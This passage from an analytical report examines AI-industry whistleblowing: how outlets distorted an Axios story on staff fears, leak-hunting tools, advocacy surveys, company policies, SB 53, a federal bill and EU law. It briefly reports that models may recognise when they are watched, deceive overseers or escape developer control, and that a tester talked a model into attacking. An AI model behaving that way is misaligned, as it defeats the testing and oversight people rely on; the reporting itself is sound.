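| The New Voice of Ukraine, 26 November | "Researchers" and "staff" | The models may be too powerful to release safely | A warning with a "may" |

Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) appeared about five hours after the Axios article. Its headline added "horror" and put "too dangerous" in quotation marks, as if quoting someone, though Axios's headlines had used "powerful" and "unsafe". The opening lines were better, keeping both the phrase "many employees" and the mention of two dozen sources. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) combined "fear" from one Axios headline with "ever" from another, then quoted Mills's first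 sentence with its attribution intact.

The largest change came from Marcus (2026), a well-known critic of the industry, who wrote in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that "dozens of employees" were "now freaking out, quite possibly with good reason". His "dozens" is consistent with Mills's two dozen, but he was counting frightened employees, while she had counted the people who talked to her, some of whom may never have worked at either company. He also replaced a judgement about releasing models with a claim about how employees felt.

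Below that sentence, Marcus embedded Mills's social media post, which had the original attribution, and urged readers to follow the link. Anyone who read Marcus's whole post could have spotted the change, but many people see only the title. Marcus also conceded that "some of this may be PR", and added that, from what he gathered, the debates were taking place "at the highest levels of the company". This would be new evidence if he had his own source, but he did not say that he had one or which company he meant.

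The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* shows changes in both directions. It describes "more than 20 interviews" with people familiar with internal discussions, which preserves the sources' vagueness better than Marcus did. It also reports that some experts expected humans to keep control. But other details moved:

- Mills's sources feared that executives *would* choose profits over safety. In the Ukrainian summary, staff "accuse management" of already putting the technology race first.
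- Some of Mills's insiders wanted companies to stop training new models "entirely". In the summary, they thought training "should be paused for now".
- The summary gives Evan Hubinger's estimate that AI could destroy humanity within a decade as a "nonzero chance". He had put it at more than 10%. A nonzero chance could be one in a million.

The summary also cited a named source, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam. He had said in September that models increasingly recognise when somebody is watching them, which makes their real behaviour harder to test. Mills's sources had made a similar point, but readers could look up Selsam's statement and his reasons. His statement supports the claim about testing but not the claim about how many employees oppose a release.

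Nine hours after publication, Mills's Axios article had several small edits, but the page's code still listed the original publication time as the time of the last change. One edit replaced "centered around" with "been debate around" in a description of the debate over whether to train new models at all, which made that question slightly less prominent. None of the edits changed the main claim.

### What the companies replied

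An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

In the replies Mills quoted, neither company denied that its employees had these fears, and Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead. Anthropic's reply is also relevant to one solution Mills discussed, in which the companies keep their strongest models to themselves and let outsiders use them only through particular products. Cancelling a model's release removes only some of the danger if the model can escape its tests or deceive its overseers.

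Marcus and The New Voice of Ukraine both left out the two companies' replies. The Ukrainian summary did report Dario Amodei's promise, made after Anthropic's stock market debut, not to speed up training and deployment without enough confidence in the models' safety. That promise partly overlaps with the spokesperson's statement, but the summary has no equivalent to OpenAI's answer. Readers of Marcus's post could easily have assumed that the companies had said nothing. They also would not have learned that neither company had disputed the story, which was the best support for it.

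### How companies look for leakers

A company has good reasons to investigate leaks, which can expose trade secrets, customers' data or security weaknesses. It may not know at first what a leak has exposed. But an investigation can also frighten an employee who wants to report a danger.

In April 2024 The Information, citing one person, reported that OpenAI had fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team, and Izmailov had spent time on it. The reporters could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked. Other employees therefore learned that OpenAI would fire people for leaking, but not which disclosures it would fire them for.

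OpenAI later restricted access to its secrets. SiliconANGLE (2025) described fingerprint scans for sensitive labs, internal systems with no internet connection by default, and stricter separation between teams. These measures were meant to protect the company's technology from outsiders, but they allegedly also slowed its staff. They also reduce the number of people who could know any given detail, so a leaked detail reveals more about its source.

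In February 2026 Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI's security staff were using ChatGPT to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appeared, the staff gave the text to a custom version of the chatbot that could search internal documents, Slack messages and email. It picked out files and channels containing the published information and listed who had access to them.

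This report also rests on an anonymous source. The listing for Palazzolo in *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT* opens with "Source", in the singular. The Decoder kept "reportedly" in its headline and wrote that nobody knew whether OpenAI had caught anyone this way. In its introduction, AIWI stated without that hedge that OpenAI "built a custom ChatGPT instance" to catch leakers, though its entry further down mentions one key source.

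Suppose a company has 3,000 employees and a reporter wants to publish two details. Sixty people could open the file containing the first, and 12 attended the meeting where someone mentioned the second. If only four people are in both groups, publishing both details cuts the list of suspects from 3,000 to four. Publishing only the first leaves 60. A careful source will therefore ask the reporter to omit the detail from the meeting, and readers lose a date or a remark that might have helped them test the story.

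Such a search can also mislead the company. The real source may have heard both details from a colleague, in which case her name is on neither list and all four suspects are innocent. Whether or not the tool works, employees who have read about it may keep to general statements such as "models are hard to control", which could have come from thousands of people. As with the right-to-warn letter, readers cannot tell whether Mills's sources held back details or had none to give.

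### What anonymity protects and what it hides

Anonymity serves the public best when an insider has information others can check and would probably stay silent if she had to give her name. The Meta employee is a clear example, because knowing that person's identity would hardly help readers judge whether Meta had written the rules.

Testimony can also be strong evidence if the sources saw different things. The 30 anonymous cases that AIWI tracked in a year include a September 2025 Business Insider report in which more than 30 current and former workers at Elon Musk's company xAI described users' requests for child sexual abuse material. Many of the workers handled different conversations, so their accounts were at least partly independent. Their accounts can also be compared with filings to the US clearing house for such material. xAI filed no reports there in 2024, while other AI companies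 filed about 67,000.

Sources who describe a shared debate are less independent. Suppose that each source estimates what proportion of her colleagues think a model is unsafe to release, and that any two estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction because the sources talk to one another. If the correlation between their errors is r, the average of n estimates is only as reliable as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

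independent ones. With r = 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, eight sources are worth about 2.6 independent witnesses and 25 sources about 3.0. No number of extra sources could raise this above 3.3. With r = 0.05, however, 25 sources are worth about 11. How far apart the sources were matters more than whether the reporter found eight or 25, and published articles rarely give readers any way to judge it.

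Anonymity can also hide what a source stands to gain. One of AIWI's cases concerns the Pentagon's demand in early 2026 that Anthropic remove restrictions on military uses of its models. AIWI lists the "insiders" as six people familiar with the matter, including senior Pentagon and administration officials. Those officials worked for the government that was pressuring Anthropic, not for the company. Their account may have been accurate, but a reader should treat an official's anonymous account of a negotiation differently from an engineer's account of a failed test.

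Mills's description of her sources would fit worried researchers, former staff, campaigners and people whose employers compete with the two companies. It would also fit employees with shares, whose motives could be mixed because warnings can serve as advertising, as Serazio points out, but a company that cannot release its best model may earn less. Neither company disputed the fears, so they are probably real, but this doesn't show how widespread they are.

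Reporters could often tell readers more about their sources without exposing them. An article could state how many sources currently work at each company, how many used the models themselves, and how many hold shares or work for a rival or a campaign group. At a company with thousands of employees, "nine current staff, four of whom tested the model" may be safe to print. If only five people tested the model, the same description would narrow the security team's search for those four sources to five people.

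## Surveys, case counts and the organisations that help insiders

Anonymous reporting can show that some AI company employees are worried, but not how many are, or what usually happens to those who speak up. Staff surveys and collections of cases are attempts to answer those questions. Much of this evidence comes from organisations that also support insiders, campaign for new laws and depend on donations.

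### What each organisation offers and needs

| Organisation | What it does for an insider | What it needs from her |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Aid | Represents her and files complaints with regulators and Congress | Evidence of something the law covers, and her consent to disclose it |
| The Signals Network | Offers legal and psychological support, and grants | Enough of her story to judge what help she needs |
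| Psst | Keeps her account in a digital safe and looks for matching reports from the same employer | Patience, and colleagues who use the safe too |
| AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) | Puts her anonymous questions to independent experts | A question that makes sense without confidential details |
| The Midas Project | Publishes collected material about a company | Documents or statements that it can print |

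AIWI's expert service, Third Opinion, would suit the hypothetical tester if she were unsure how alarming her result was. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the insider and AIWI choose the experts together, and the insider consults them through a secure platform. Leaving out confidential details would protect the tester but limit what experts can tell her, because an expert who doesn't know which safeguards failed can only describe what would be worrying in general.

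Psst's safe is for people who would speak if somebody else did, like the hesitant engineers in Kuran's model. If the colleagues haven't talked to each other, a match is also corroboration. But it needs at least two deposits. Suppose ten employees have seen the same problem and each independently has a 10% chance of using the safe. The chance of a match is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.26.

If only four employees have seen the problem, it falls to about 5%. The safe should therefore work better for practices that many people can see than for a test result known to one small team.

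The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, published the OpenAI Files with the Tech Oversight Project in June 2025. The archive collects documents, statements and press reports about OpenAI's leadership and governance, most of them already public. This kind of archive makes it easier to find sources that support each other, but it can also make one source look like several, for example if a memo appears next to three articles about it.

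These organisations also have to show donors that they are useful, which is hard when their successes may go unseen. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and has donated to AIWI, pointed out that nobody will call AIWI if everything goes well. A famous case is much easier to show a donor than a problem that a company quietly fixed.

### What employees told AIWI

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, described its 2025 survey of AI company staff in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. AIWI circulated a separate link for each company through its network and directly to individuals, then added a public call for responses. It did not collect names or contact details. Koch reported these early results:

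- 55% worked at companies that claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, but did not know it existed or where to find it.
- About half had little confidence in their own ability to judge risks.
- More than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers.
- None were confident that the government would understand their concern or act on it.

Koch added that most had received no training on reporting, and that some did not know whether they could take a concern to the board.

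People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may well be more worried or distrustful than their colleagues, which would exaggerate the last result. Awareness of support organisations among all staff could be even lower than the survey found, because AIWI recruited partly through its own contacts, who should be unusually likely to have heard of such groups.

The number of respondents matters too. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign to make companies publish their policies, cites the survey and separate interviews without giving a number for either. If all of n randomly chosen employees gave the same answer, the share of all staff who would answer differently could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

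1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten respondents that is 26%, and for 100 it is 3%. AIWI's respondents were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The findings changed slightly even when people in AIWI's circle repeated them. Labenz introduced the 55% result as describing "the majority of frontier lab insiders", although it described only the respondents. He also said Koch had talked to a hundred insiders, and Koch corrected this to 170 governance researchers and some insiders. On the campaign page, one employee expects that official channels "would likely result in subtle, indirect consequences". Koch said in the interview that he was rephrasing this sentence, but his version left out "likely".

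AIWI has since designed a second survey with Coventry University, for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The survey asks what concerns employees could raise, how they evaluate them, what stops them from speaking and which channels they would use. It includes trivial questions that only someone inside these companies should be able to answer, to screen out impostors. On the survey page, AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. This contradiction might deter careful employees from taking part. AIWI plans to publish a report.

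The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes a study of AI engineers more generally, in which workplace culture kept them from acting on risks they recognised.

### How dangerous internal reporting is

AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But most people report internally first, including 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021. If both figures described the same population, the risk for people who started inside the company, relative to everyone else, would be

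(0.95 / 0.75) / (0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 6.3.

The two describe different populations, since one covers retaliation cases and the other covers people who won awards. The direction is still plausible, because an employer can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit, advises insiders to be very cautious about internal channels. Its leader is Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the 2024 complaint about OpenAI's contracts. He has long experience of retaliation cases, but lawyers mostly meet people whose internal reports went badly.

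Beri and Baker found retaliation in 57–67% of their 30 cases and damage to career prospects in 43–57%. They give ranges because they could not establish what had happened in some cases. Their sample is made up of well-known whistleblowers, so the figures don't measure the risk to an employee who raises a concern in a meeting.

### What companies' policies promise

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks, compared nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index scored the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 items, from reporting channels to protection for people who disclose AI risks.

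| Company | What outsiders could read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework | 5.7 |
| Google | A code of conduct, but not its internal policies | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A general policy on raising concerns | 5.4 |
| Meta | A harassment policy and a code of conduct | 4.7 |
| xAI | A brief statement that staff have protections | 1.0 |
| Alibaba | A code of ethics | 0.5 |
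| Mistral | A brief statement that a policy exists | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | Nothing | 0.0 |

The institute gave zero where it had no information, so a low score may reflect secrecy rather than a bad policy. It also counted companies' answers to a questionnaire, which is how Google came second without publishing its internal policies.

Companies' survey answers can mislead. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a question on whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI chose "Full", but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct, but acknowledges in the appendix for the European Union that the law there sometimes protects them.

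The institute seems to have made its own mistake in the other direction. It gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although under the policy staff can exchange messages anonymously with the company through its Integrity Line. Replacing that zero with a ten would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct because, the company says, people can disagree about safety in good faith. One of OpenAI's investigation teams looks into credible reports that someone broke the law or company policy. When an employee escalates a safety concern, the compliance team and specialists check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which the policy says is not "a formal investigation". The hypothetical tester could therefore learn that the proper executives had considered her result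 and decided to release the model anyway. Staff may also report to a public authority without telling the company.

AIWI had given OpenAI 13 recommendations on its earlier, three-page policy. AIWI judged that the new 13-page version addressed eight of them at least partly, but still offered no way to appeal and no figures on how well the system worked. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the advice arrived, so the eight changes do not show how much influence AIWI had.

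Anthropic's policy is narrower and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. When Anthropic published the reporting policy in December 2025, reports went to the executive responsible for those rules, and reports about him went to the company's president. AIWI praised Anthropic for publishing without pressure from regulators or a scandal. Publishing was Anthropic's choice, although three months earlier California had passed a law, SB 53, that required large AI developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel.

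None of the nine companies scored anything for measuring how well its system works. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published statistics on whistleblowing cases. A low number of reports may mean that a company has few problems or that its staff are afraid to report them. AIWI also cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US firms, in which firms with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines.

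A company with a good policy on paper can still silence critics. Meta scored 4.7 while it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. She faced a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

### What "100%" means

AIWI's collection of cases gives a much more hopeful picture than its survey. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases about AI safety or major technology companies. By March 2026 it had published six with named insiders and 16 with anonymous ones. It chose the 16 from 30 anonymous cases it had tracked over a year because they concerned AI safety, not because they had succeeded. But it could find only cases that had already become public.

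AIWI's claim that "100% of cases resulted in company impact" refers to the six named cases and depends on counting scrutiny as impact, though almost any famous case attracts scrutiny. In the post that launched the collection, AIWI makes the stronger claim that "some form of company-level change resulted" in every named case.

AIWI's own summaries list a change to a product or to the company in only four of the six cases, those involving Dragonfly, Gebru, Krupski and Jones. Krupski's is doubtful, because the investigation that led to Tesla's recall began before his report. For Haugen and the right-to-warn signatories, the summaries list scrutiny and influence on laws. AIWI could fairly have added OpenAI's retreat over its exit agreements. A stricter count therefore gives three to five of the six, depending on how generously one assigns credit.

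The anonymous cases have a different problem. Like the Pentagon officials in the Anthropic case, some of the other "insiders" never worked for the company concerned. According to AIWI's own descriptions:

- A former Pentagon contracting official and unnamed defence analysts were the sources for a story about xAI's military contract.
- Nearly 20 people with knowledge of Elon Musk's government cost-cutting team, including federal employees, were behind a report that it used xAI's chatbot to monitor civil servants.
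- Named leaders of non-profits were the main sources on OpenAI's subpoenas, which makes the case neither anonymous nor mostly internal.

These people's accounts are not evidence that AI company staff are speaking up more often, even if they are all true. AIWI says anonymous disclosures in one year outnumbered its named cases from nearly a decade, but it gathered the two groups in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show a trend. Of the well-known whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, only 13% had reported anonymously.

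AIWI also makes smaller errors. It says that OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but its entries include seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. It also lists a French police raid on xAI's offices as a consequence of a Washington Post article published days earlier, but police could hardly have prepared a raid in that time unless an investigation was already under way.

### The people a collection cannot count

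Suppose 200 employees at several companies each notice a serious problem. These invented figures show what happens to them:

| What happens | Employees |
|---|---|
| They say nothing | 120 |
| They tell the company, which fixes the problem | 30 |
| They tell the company, get nowhere and give up | 35 |
| They then go outside, but nobody publishes the story | 5 |
| Their story becomes public, but the company changes nothing | 4 |
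| Their story becomes public and the company changes course | 6 |

Someone collecting public cases finds only the last ten people. Six of them got a change, so the collector would calculate a success rate of 60%, or 100% if publicity counts as impact. But 15 people went outside, so that route worked for 6 in 15, or 40%. Of all 200 people who noticed a problem, 36 (18%) saw the company act.

The collection is just as misleading about internal channels. They worked for 30 of the 80 people who tried them (38%), almost the same rate as going outside. But all ten public cases involve someone whose internal report failed, so the channels appear never to work.

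A company could have very few public cases because it fixes nearly every problem or because it frightens everyone into silence. Outsiders could begin to tell which if companies published how many internal reports they received, what they did about them and how many of the people who reported later left. Anonymous staff surveys would still be needed to count those who said nothing.

### A legal threat and OpenAI's subpoenas

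Companies sometimes pressure the organisations as well as the insiders. Koch told Transformer, for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, that an AI company had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* later reported the letter too. If AIWI was the source both times, the second report added no evidence. The company could not give its side without identifying itself.

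The best-known dispute began in 2025, when OpenAI was defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its corporate restructuring. The company served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on non-profits that had criticised it. AIWI counts more than seven recipients and says the subpoenas asked for communications with Musk, funding details and discussions about SB 53.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X that October. He pointed out that Encode AI, one of the recipients, had filed a court brief supporting Musk, and said Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. That was a reasonable question in a lawsuit brought by the owner of xAI, but it is a weaker reason for demanding documents about a California bill.

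Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked his group for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee it had talked to about the restructuring. An insider who had confided in the group would have had good reason to worry, whatever OpenAI intended. Attorney–client privilege normally protects what an insider tells a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid, but it doesn't usually cover a conversation with a campaigner. AIWI also reports that one non-profit lost its insurance coverage.

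Even AIWI's account of this episode misattributes an accusation. It says that Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly called the company's conduct "dishonest & intimidating". Achiam wrote, more mildly, that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had written about dishonesty and intimidation. Attributing her accusation to a current employee made it look like evidence from inside the company.

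### Who pays

It is fair to ask who funds these organisations, because donors can influence which concerns they take up. Labenz told his listeners that he had donated to AIWI, helped it raise funds and volunteered for it. He said he did this because he had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, taken his worries about the testing to the board, and lost his place in the programme. Listeners could take that history into account when he praised AIWI's work.

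Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, so OpenAI had some reason to wonder about his links to AI safety groups. But a donation ten years earlier does not show that he directed anyone's work in 2025, and groups with the same donor can disagree.

The graders' personal ties matter too. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, was one of seven experts who graded companies for the institute's 2026 index, less than a year after the dispute over OpenAI's subpoena to Encode. The index averages the experts' grades, so if she had marked OpenAI down by a full grade, its result would have fallen by only about a seventh of a grade. The institute itself scored the whistleblowing policies.

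## Hearings, bills and laws: what reached the statute book

Several organisations that help insiders also campaign for laws to protect them. Legislators can turn an insider's request into a binding rule, but they can also cite her warning to support something she never asked for. The right-to-warn letter of June 2024 is a good way to check whether laws matched what insiders requested, because its four principles are specific enough to compare with later laws.

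### Four insiders before the Senate

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal heard from people who had worked inside technology companies. It was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to his office's *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses. Only two had been at OpenAI, William Saunders as a researcher and Helen Toner as a board member, and Saunders had signed the letter. Margaret Mitchell had worked at Google, where she co-wrote the paper that led to Timnit Gebru's departure, and David Evan Harris had worked at Meta.

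The transcript published by Hendrix (2024), in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, records what each of them asked for:

- Saunders wanted a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after a model's release, and an independent oversight body.
- Toner proposed six measures: transparency rules, research on measuring AI and making it safe, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government, and clearer liability for harm.
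- Harris wanted binding rules instead of voluntary ones, liability for AI companies, and labels on AI-generated content that are hard to remove.
- Mitchell asked for research funding and compulsory documentation, and supported more help for whistleblowers.

Three of the four therefore raised whistleblowing in their opening statements. Blumenthal had just summarised the framework he was drafting with Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican. It covered licensing, oversight, transparency, watermarks and liability, but he did not mention whistleblowers. The first three senators to ask questions began with shrinking safety teams, Sam Altman's candour, and how a government can regulate something it does not understand.

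Blumenthal also made one forecast sound firmer. He said that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" for AI as capable as people. Toner said that many people at the leading companies thought they might reach that level in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be as close as one to three. Saunders called three years "plausible".

Questions under oath can also prevent distortion. Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurance that OpenAI tests its systems extensively before release, and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She replied that the company's activities could fairly be described that way, and that the real questions were how much testing is enough and who decides. A simple yes or no would have made a better headline but left out those questions.

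Toner also supported Daniel Kokotajlo's claim about India, testifying that Microsoft had launched GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users there without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. She had been on OpenAI's board at the time, but she presented the incident as something the press had already reported because she still had confidentiality obligations. This makes it hard to tell how much of her answer was independent corroboration.

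The full text of the letter reached the Senate as an appendix to Saunders's *Written Testimony* (2024), and Blumenthal put the witnesses' written statements on the record. Anyone in Congress could now quote the letter correctly, which Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan had failed to do a month earlier. Saunders himself mistakenly introduced it as a letter that he "and other OpenAI employees signed", although two of the signatories came from Google DeepMind. He also left the letter's boldest request, the freedom to publish confidential information, out of his spoken statement, so it appeared only in the appendix.

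### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its whistleblower provisions apply to companies that train the largest AI models.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, would probably not have qualified. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have covered contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened its safeguards.

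They may report a concern if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

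Covered employees may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, ask a judge to block the punishment while the case continues, and recover her legal fees if she wins. She has to show that her report contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action even if she had not made the report.

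The hypothetical tester in Bullock and Arnold's paper evaluates models for danger, so SB 53 probably covers her, but it may not cover her evidence. Her team expects cyberattacks costing tens of millions of dollars, far below the law's $1 billion threshold, so she would have to argue that crippled infrastructure could seriously injure more than 50 people. She would also have to show that the model could attack without meaningful human oversight, but her test showed that a person could talk it into attacking. The law also forbids misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, but to use that rule she would first have to show that the risk was catastrophic.

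Winshell's word "illusion" is too strong for a safety researcher who tells the attorney general that a model can help make a biological weapon. It is fairer for most of the researcher's colleagues, who still have to rely on California's older law and so must identify a legal violation.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025, eight months after the hearing. The official record lists three Republican sponsors, including Grassley, and three Democratic ones. Two of the sponsors, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, had been at the hearing, but Bullock and Arnold credit the bill more to the dispute over OpenAI's exit papers. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a matching bill in the House.

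Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, so he cannot schedule its first vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. In mid-2025 Bullock and Arnold knew of no substantial opposition from the industry. The bill was still pending in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to widen it. It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers have passed it.

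The bill would protect more people than SB 53 does, because it covers current and former employees and independent contractors in any role. They could report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security weakness that might let outsiders steal a model, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could tell a manager, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress, and no contract could waive these rights.

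Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but object to its wording about failing to respond appropriately. No other federal whistleblower law contains this wording, and the bill does not define it. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and the company could cite almost any response in its defence. The tester would face this problem because her company did add safeguards. She would have to persuade a court that safeguards her colleagues considered easy to circumvent were not an appropriate response.

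Their second objection concerns outside evaluators. A researcher at an organization like METR may test a model under a partnership agreement without being the developer's employee or contractor, so she might have no protection if she found that the developer was reporting her results selectively. METR is also not on the list of people staff may report to. The bill would therefore do little for someone like Tomek Korbak, who said OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, unless that person had also told a manager or an official about a danger.

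A successful claimant would get her job back, along with damages and double back pay with interest. The bill does not say whether back pay includes equity. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and she is out of work for a year. If the court counts only her cash salary, double back pay comes to

2 × $278,500 = $557,000,

which is what she lost. If it counts equity too, she gets twice that. For a single year, then, the doubling roughly makes up for leaving equity out. But many employees hold several years of unvested shares, whose value may have risen sharply, and an award based on cash salary could then cover only a small part of the loss. Gitau and colleagues, who want the bill to name equity explicitly, write of a remedy that covers 20–30% of the harm.

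### Europe's channel and directive

The European Union adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019 and settled the text of its AI Act before the right-to-warn letter appeared, so the letter cannot have influenced either. Both still show how a different legal system handles the same requests.

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for reports of breaches of the AI Act. Insiders can exchange messages with the office anonymously. Karl Koch and Abra Ganz, who wrote the critique of the American bill with two others, had advised on the channel. The directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026.

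The directive covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. If an employer punishes someone who made a protected report, it must prove that it acted for another reason. Contracts cannot waive these rights. National laws supply the details, so remedies vary by country.

A person can also go to the press and keep her protection if she has already reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She can go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that reporting to the authority would lead to retaliation, or that it would achieve little.

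The directive's main limitation is that it protects only people who report a breach of the law or conduct that defeats the law's purpose, not those who think a legal project is dangerous. The hypothetical tester would have a stronger claim, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and ignoring her result could breach that duty. If she worked in San Francisco, she could still write to regulators in Brussels, but European employment law would probably not help her much if her American employer dismissed her.

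### Four principles, three sets of rules

| Principle in the letter | California's SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | EU directive and AI Act (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No ban on risk-related criticism, and no threat to vested equity | Narrowed: contracts cannot block reports to the listed recipients, but can still restrict public criticism | Narrowed: contracts cannot waive the right to report, and equity is not mentioned | Narrowed: contracts cannot waive the right to report breaches |
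| 2. A verifiably anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly met: large developers need an anonymous internal channel, with summaries for directors | Missing: no company has to set up an anonymous channel | Partly met: the AI Office takes anonymous reports, but there is no independent organisation |
| 3. Freedom to raise concerns with the public and all those bodies, while protecting trade secrets | Narrowed: officials and people inside the company only | Narrowed: officials, Congress and people inside the company only | Narrowed: authorities and, under conditions, the public, but only about breaches |
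| 4. No retaliation for publishing confidential risk information after other processes fail | Missing | Missing | Partly met: protected when authorities fail to act, if the information concerns a breach |

Neither American measure in the table protects insiders who tell the public, but both protect some reports of dangers that break no law. The lack of such protection was the letter's main complaint about existing rules. European law protects some disclosures to the press, but only if they concern a breach. The signatories wanted both protections, and none of the three measures provides both. Coxon's posts would not have qualified under any of them, because he told the public first and alleged no violation.

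Gitau and colleagues want Congress to protect public disclosure on conditions similar to those in the letter and the directive, with an exception for classified information. But in their companion guide, two of them, Ganz and Koch, advise against asking for this protection, perhaps for tactical reasons.

### The case for keeping protection narrow

The usual reason for limiting who may receive a report is to protect trade secrets. Officials have a duty to handle an evaluation carefully, but a newspaper's readers include the company's competitors. Bullock and Arnold think the federal bill handles this sensibly by protecting only reports made inside the company or to the government. They also point out that it would require no testing or paperwork from companies, only that they not retaliate. That may be why people who usually oppose AI regulation, including the investor Martin Casado, reacted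 favourably to SB 53.

Security is a stronger argument against public disclosure. Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls and stolen GPT-4. Publishing the details while that was possible would have helped thieves. A source can describe the danger without revealing a working method, but may misjudge what an attacker could use, and nobody can take the information back.

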